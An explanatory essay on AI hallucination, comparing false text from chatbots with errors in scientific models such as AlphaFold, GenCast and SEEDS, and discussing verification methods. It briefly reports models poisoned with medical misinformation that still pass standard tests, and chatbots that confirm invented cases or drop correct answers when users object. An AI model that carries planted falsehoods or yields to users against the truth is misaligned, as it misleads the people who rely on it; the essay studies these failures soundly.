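False advice can leave people worse off than no advice. Chiara Marcoccia, Walter Quattrociocchi and Valerio Capraro ran five experiments in which 3,132 participants answered hard questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's shirts in *Bend It Like Beckham*. With advice from an AI that was often wrong, participants gave a third as many correct answers as without it and felt more than twice as confident, according to PCWPlus' *A téves AI-tanácsoktól háromszor pontatlanabbak lettek az emberek*. The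 researchers chose questions that AI gets wrong and that few people can answer from memory, so the result shows how much bad advice can mislead people but doesn't measure how AI affects their accuracy on ordinary questions.

### How false text spreads

A false statement that reaches one reader does limited damage, but it can do more if somebody publishes it, others cite it, and a later model learns it. The evidence is stronger for some of these steps than for others.

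There is good evidence that false text gets published, and not only as invented references. In June 2026, Techdirt carried a complaint from the Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American digital rights group, about a site called News-USA Today. In two months, the site had quoted five nonexistent people as experts from the group.

There is also some evidence that false text is entering the scholarly and legal record. Researchers cited the bixonimania hoax in a journal, and operators of legal databases have had to decide how to represent invented cases because real court decisions now mention them by name.

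False pages can then influence chatbots that search the web, even if the chatbots were never trained on those pages. The AI Downside describes a second audit, by Trellner Research, of three linked websites with 215,128 machine-made pages recommending software. The websites had become the third-largest source of evidence for Perplexity's product recommendations. The audit shows that mass-produced text can reach users through web search, but it does not show how many of the recommendations were bad.

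The least certain step is whether false text returns to models through training. The nonsense phrase "vegetative electron microscopy" did pass from web text into several models, but it probably began with a scanning or translation error, not with AI. Yin warns that invented references threaten future research as people and AI systems draw on the existing literature. The audit measured how many there are but did not trace any into a later model. A reference that appears in a single paper would probably have little effect on such a model, but the danger grows as people copy it.

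Some researchers fear a broader decline as models train on the output of other models. In 2024 Ilia Shumailov and colleagues trained a series of language models, each on text generated by the one before. Rare content disappeared first, and later models produced nonsense. Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues showed the same year that adding the generated text to the original data, instead of replacing that data, can prevent this decline. That is closer to what happens on the web, where old pages mostly stay up.

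Neither experiment tested whether particular false claims become more common. A model could keep its general quality and still learn a falsehood that many pages repeat. Similarly, Alber and colleagues poisoned models with medical misinformation, and the models still passed standard medical tests.

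## How the harms differ between text and scientific prediction

Invented legal citations have caused far more documented harm than invented protein structures, even though looking up a citation takes minutes and testing a predicted structure can take months of laboratory work. The table compares four cases.

| | Citation in a legal brief | Health advice from a chatbot | Predicted protein structure | Cyclone forecast |
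|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who relies on it | judge and client | the user, often alone | researchers | forecasters and the public |
| What would reveal an error | a search of court records | a doctor or a good reference work | an experiment | the weather itself |
| How soon | minutes, once someone looks | perhaps never | weeks or months | days |
| Cost of the check | almost nothing | low, for people who know where to look | high | nothing, but it comes too late |
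| Who is hurt meanwhile | the client and the other side | the user | the project, mainly in time and money | people in the storm's path |

The harms from errors in structure prediction and forecasting differ as much from each other as from the harms of false text. An incorrect predicted structure will probably fail in laboratory tests before it can harm a patient. A forecast can be checked without an experiment once the predicted time arrives, but by then people have already decided whether to evacuate. Errors in medical scans are more like forecast errors, because a doctor may treat a patient before anyone repeats the scan.

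Scientists also write text, and they don't check all of it. MediaPost's *when hallucinations come for medical research* describes a study of almost 2.5 million biomedical papers. In 2023, one paper in 2,828 cited at least one work that doesn't exist. The rate rose to one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026. People invent references too, so AI may not account for all of them. Nature (2026) reports that the researcher Guillaume Cabanac found a citation of his work that he didn't recognise. The title resembled that of one of his preprints, but the reference gave the wrong journal and a link that didn't lead to the preprint.

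### Rathkopf's argument

Rathkopf (2025) argues that scientists can tolerate hallucination. He counts a hallucination as corrosive only if it would change a scientific conclusion and researchers have no systematic way to anticipate it. A six-fingered hand in a generated picture is easy to anticipate because people know to count the fingers. A false bend in a part of a protein that nobody is studying may not change any conclusion.

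He accepts that generative models will keep hallucinating and that nobody can trace each error to a particular flaw in the model. But scientists have knowledge of proteins and weather that doesn't come from the model. They can use it to discourage errors during training, discard bad outputs and attach warnings to doubtful ones. The workflow around the model can therefore be reliable even if the model is not.

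His 2026 version still counts only errors that the model itself produced. The output must also misrepresent its subject when read in the usual way, and the distortion must be unintended. This last condition excludes deliberate simplifications, such as a physicist's frictionless surface, whose users allow for the distortion. The definition no longer depends on whether the output misleads anyone. A false helix with a low confidence score is still a hallucination, but researchers can tell from the score that they shouldn't rely on the helix.

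As Rathkopf says, the argument applies only where scientists know enough to build such a workflow. It also doesn't show that most laboratories have one. *Why an overreliance on AI-driven modelling is bad for science* (2025) warns that AI could do science more harm than good without clear protocols for catching errors.

Hallucinations in scientific prediction do less harm when researchers test a model's output before anyone relies on it. This happens with a drug candidate that is going to the laboratory anyway, but not with a cyclone forecast, which people have to act on before it can be tested. Some philosophers would say that science needs less protection from hallucination because testing is part of the process. Eamon Duede argued in 2023 that AI serves to suggest hypotheses, which researchers then test, and *Advancing the Scientific Method with Large Language Models* (2025) asks whether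 hallucinations could be a steady source of new conjectures. Rathkopf replies that discovery and justification are hard to separate, because researchers use a model's track record to decide which outputs to rely on.

### How much theory the models contain

Rathkopf (2025) overstated how much theory is built into AlphaFold and GenCast by describing both as using physics-informed loss functions, which penalise predictions that break physical rules.

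AlphaFold 2 was trained with chemical penalties. For AlphaFold 3, Abramson and colleagues dropped them from training and applied penalties only when ranking finished candidates. In the PoseBusters test, they divided a candidate's score by 100 if the small molecule had the wrong mirror-image form or collided with the protein. A faulty candidate with a score of 0.90 would drop to 0.009 and rank below a sound one with 0.40. But if all 25 candidates are faulty, dividing every score by 100 leaves their order unchanged, and the software returns a faulty structure.

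Penalties in the ranking also reduced overlaps between atoms but did not eliminate them. In extreme cases, whole protein chains overlapped. Nearly all the remaining overlaps were in very large complexes of proteins with DNA or RNA.

GenCast's training loss has no physics in it either. Price and colleagues give it as a weighted average of squared errors. Leaving out a further weight for the amount of noise, each term is

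wⱼ aᵢ (Yᵢⱼ − Zᵢⱼ)²

Here Z is the actual change in the weather since the previous map and Y is the network's estimate of it. The index i stands for a place and j for a quantity, such as temperature at a certain altitude. The weight w reflects the importance of the quantity, and a is the area of the grid cell. The formula penalizes an error that breaks a law of physics no more than an equally large error that doesn't.

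GenCast gets its information about physics from data. A physical model helped produce the ERA5 maps, and conventional methods estimate the current weather from which each forecast starts. GenCast therefore follows physical laws only as far as it has learned them from examples.

The AI weather model GenCast has not learned all the physics of the atmosphere. *Good Forecast, Missing Physics* describes a study in which Hisu Kim, Jin-Ho Yoon and their team examined a year of GenCast's forecasts of winds at the height of the jet stream. At large scales, the differences between forecasts grew much as they would in the real atmosphere. At scales below about 400 kilometres, the winds looked like random noise. Their energy rose over time, whereas in physics-based models it drains away. Kim suspects that the noise is left over from the diffusion process GenCast uses to generate forecasts.

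*Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues, 2026) compared four AI systems on forecasts that began on 26 June 2021. The three trained purely on data, including GenCast, did not reproduce the expected transfer of energy from small scales to larger ones. NeuralGCM-ENS, which has a physics-based core, reproduced it but had too little energy at smaller scales. One starting date is weak evidence, though the result for GenCast fits Kim and Yoon's.

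These studies contradict what Rathkopf wrote about GenCast's training but support his wider argument in one way. GenCast had scored very well on the usual accuracy measures, and researchers found the fault because they already knew how wind energy should behave. His 2026 version correctly places AlphaFold 3's penalties in the ranking step, and its main weather example is another system, SEEDS.

### SEEDS and impossible weather

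SEEDS is a diffusion model from Google Research that turns a few weather forecasts into many. In *SEEDS*, Li, Carver and colleagues (2023) gave the model two of the 31 forecasts in a physics-based American ensemble and had it generate 512 forecasts. Each generated forecast is a global map of eight quantities for a single date.

The extra forecasts help with rare events. If an event has probability p, an ensemble of N independent forecasts estimates that probability with a typical relative error of

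√((1 − p)/(pN))

For an event with a 1% chance, the error in its estimated probability is about 180% with 31 forecasts and 44% with 512. Reducing the error to 10% takes about 10,000 forecasts, the number Li and colleagues give. Running a physics-based model that many times would take an extremely large amount of computing, whereas SEEDS generates 512 maps in less than three minutes.

Like a GenCast run, each map shows only a possible future. Rathkopf argues that it is a hallucination if it shows something that could not happen. His example is the balance between air pressure and gravity. Warm air is less dense than cold air, so a warm layer has to be thicker to produce the same drop in pressure:

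thickness = (R × T/g) × ln(p₁/p₂)

R is a constant for air (287 joules per kilogram per kelvin), T is the layer's average temperature in kelvins, g is gravity, and p₁ and p₂ are the pressures at the bottom and top. Between 1,000 and 500 hectopascals, the layer is about 5.5 kilometres thick at −3°C and 5.7 kilometres thick at 7°C. A map that showed the layer ten degrees warmer but not about 200 metres thicker would be physically impossible, even if every number on it looked normal.

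Such errors are hard to screen for. SEEDS gives the temperature at only two heights, so even this check would be approximate. Li and colleagues found that the generated maps had realistic spatial patterns overall but, as Rathkopf notes, they also acknowledge that individual maps may contain hallucinations.

He argues that this does little damage, because one bad map among 512 changes a forecast probability by at most 0.2 percentage points. But the argument holds only if bad maps are uncommon and don't all err in the same direction. If 100 of the 512 wrongly showed a storm, the forecast probability would be about 20 points too high, and generating more maps in the same way would not correct it.

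Forecasts are most likely to share errors in extreme weather. When Sun and colleagues trained FourCastNet without strong cyclones, all its forecasts underestimated Hurricane Lee's strength. SEEDS has some protection that FourCastNet lacked, because its two starting forecasts come from a physics-based model and may already show the storm. Li and colleagues also tested the ensemble's probabilities on forecasts from 349 days in 2022. But Rathkopf accepts that such tests justify trust in a future forecast only if conditions are similar, which they may not be in a record storm.

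### Pritchard's objection

In *Generative AI is untrustworthy*, the philosopher Pritchard (2026) accepts that generative AI is usually right but argues that trusting it still can't give anyone knowledge. A trustworthy source has to be safe, meaning it could not easily have been wrong. A parachute that opens 99% of the time is not safe if a design flaw makes it nearly fail on every jump.

He uses a lottery ticket to make the same point about beliefs. Someone who concludes from the long odds alone that their ticket has lost is almost certainly right, but they don't know it, because the ticket would have won if a few balls had fallen differently. Someone who reads the result in a respected newspaper does know it, because such newspapers take care to print the right numbers.

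Pritchard argues that generative AI resembles reasoning from the odds. In his view, it usually gives true answers because it imitates expert ones, but it is indifferent to truth, so it could easily have given a false one. Part of his evidence is weak, namely that chatbots usually withdraw a false statement as soon as a user challenges it. The lawyer Steven Schwartz received a reply from ChatGPT that its invented case was real, and Gao and colleagues found that models also abandon correct answers when users object.

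His verdict is also too broad. A model trained on thousands of documents that name a country's capital could not easily get it wrong, but a model guessing a birthday easily could. If safety is the test, it should apply to kinds of questions rather than to generative AI as a whole.

Pritchard and Rathkopf disagree less than it might seem. Pritchard allows that people can gain knowledge with the help of AI if they have independent support for its output, and Rathkopf's workflows are meant to provide something similar. But Rathkopf counts a true belief from a sufficiently reliable workflow as knowledge, whereas Pritchard does not if an error could easily have occurred in the case at hand, even when the error rate is low.

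### Checks on text

One common safeguard for chatbots is retrieval, which gives the model documents to work from. Typically, software divides a collection of documents into passages and converts each passage into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It converts the user's question in the same way, finds the passages with the most similar numbers and adds those passages to the prompt. The model can then give a birthday that was missing from its training data.

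Retrieval reduces hallucinations, but people still need to check the answers. The legal research tools that Varun Magesh and colleagues tested still hallucinated on up to a third of questions, compared with 43% for GPT-4 without retrieval. The search may find a page containing false information, as happened with bixonimania, or the model may misread an accurate page.

Semantic entropy needs no documents. Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues at Oxford presented it in *Nature* in 2024 as a way to detect answers that a model makes up arbitrarily. The software asks the model the same question several times, typically ten. A language model then groups the answers by meaning, putting two together if each implies the other. In its simplest form, the score is

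entropy = −Σ p(c) ln p(c)

where p(c) is the share of answers in group c. If all ten answers mean the same thing, the entropy is 0. If nine agree and one differs, it is 0.33, and if all ten differ, it is 2.30. A high score suggests that the model is guessing.

Farquhar and colleagues tested the method on 30 combinations of models and question sets. It had an average AUROC of 0.79, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. A version that ignored meaning and used only the probabilities of the exact wording scored 0.69.

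Like the two-answer check that Kalai and colleagues tried, Farquhar and colleagues' method misses errors that a model repeats, such as a popular myth. Farquhar and colleagues say it isn't meant to catch these. The method also multiplies the computation needed for each question.

The value of any check depends on how often it misses the model's errors:

undetected errors = error rate × share of errors the check misses

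Suppose a model gives wrong answers 10% of the time. If an outside check misses 5% of those errors, 0.5% of all answers are wrong and undetected. If the model checks itself and approves 80% of its errors, that share rises to 8%. These numbers are hypothetical, but they show why Schwartz gained so little by asking ChatGPT about a case it had supplied.

### Checks on scientific predictions

Scientific models more often come with a built-in measure of doubt. AlphaFold attaches a pLDDT score to each part of a structure, and an ensemble shows how much its forecasts disagree. To find out whether that disagreement is a good guide to error, meteorologists calculate

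ratio = √((M + 1)/M) × spread/error

Dividing the spread of a set of weather forecasts, called an ensemble, by its error shows whether the ensemble is overconfident. The spread is how far the forecasts typically lie from their average, and the error is how far that average lies from the actual weather. A ratio near 1 is good. If 50 forecasts have a spread of one degree but their average is off by two, the ratio is about 0.5 and the ensemble is overconfident. Price and colleagues found that GenCast's ratio was usually close to 1. An ensemble they made with GraphCast, which is designed to give a single forecast, was consistently overconfident.

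People can act sensibly on an uncertain forecast if it comes with good probabilities. If preparing costs C and being caught unprepared costs L, preparing is worthwhile when the probability is above C/L. Suppose relief supplies for a heatwave cost a twentieth of the damage they would prevent. The threshold is then 5%, so if three out of 50 forecasts predict a heatwave, the 6% probability is enough to justify sending the supplies. A chatbot's reader usually gets one answer, with no probability to compare against a threshold.

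pLDDT and the spread of an ensemble's predictions have the same weakness as semantic entropy, because all three depend on the model being tested. A protein model can be confidently wrong about a helix, just as a language model can confidently repeat a myth. Experiments give independent evidence, but people can misinterpret that too, as the dispute over MatterGen's tantalum compound shows.

Ars Technica's *The weather and climate science AI revolution isn’t revolutionary* (2026) mentions a forecast map from a US National Weather Service office that showed nonexistent places in Idaho, including "Whata Bod". Anyone who lived in the area could see the mistake without a special test, whereas it took specialists to find the noise in GenCast's winds.

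### Mathematics as a test case

Mathematical proofs are text, but a program can check some of them as strictly as any experiment tests a prediction. In October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model. The Xena Project, which promotes computer-checked mathematics, reported in November that about 45% of the manuscripts came with proof code that a computer can check.

A proof checker such as Lean accepts a proof only if every step follows from the axioms or from earlier results under fixed rules. It rejects a false step however fluent the argument is. The check doesn't depend on the model that wrote the proof, and anyone can repeat it. A person still has to check that the formal statement means the same as the claim in the paper.

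OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts a day after posting them because of a sign error, according to Retraction Watch. A sign error is easy to overlook in a long argument, but a checker rejects any formal step that doesn't follow because of it. The three withdrawals are 0.4% of the 722 manuscripts, but the true error rate could be higher, since one day is very little time to read that many. Roughly 400 came without code, so mathematicians have to check those by reading them.

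An independent check seems to matter more than whether an output is text or a scientific prediction. A computer-checked proof deserves more trust than a high-confidence predicted structure for a disordered protein region, even when a language model wrote the proof. The type of output still matters somewhat, because AlphaFold's developers can build checks around one well-understood subject, while a chatbot has to answer questions about anything. No program can verify whether a summary is fair or a treatment suits a particular patient.

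The court cases show that having a check available is not enough, since Schwartz could have searched for *Varghese* before his colleague filed the brief. When OpenAI supplied proof code, readers could run the check immediately. Courts could similarly have software look up every citation when a lawyer files a document. That would catch most invented cases, but not real cases that the lawyer had misdescribed.
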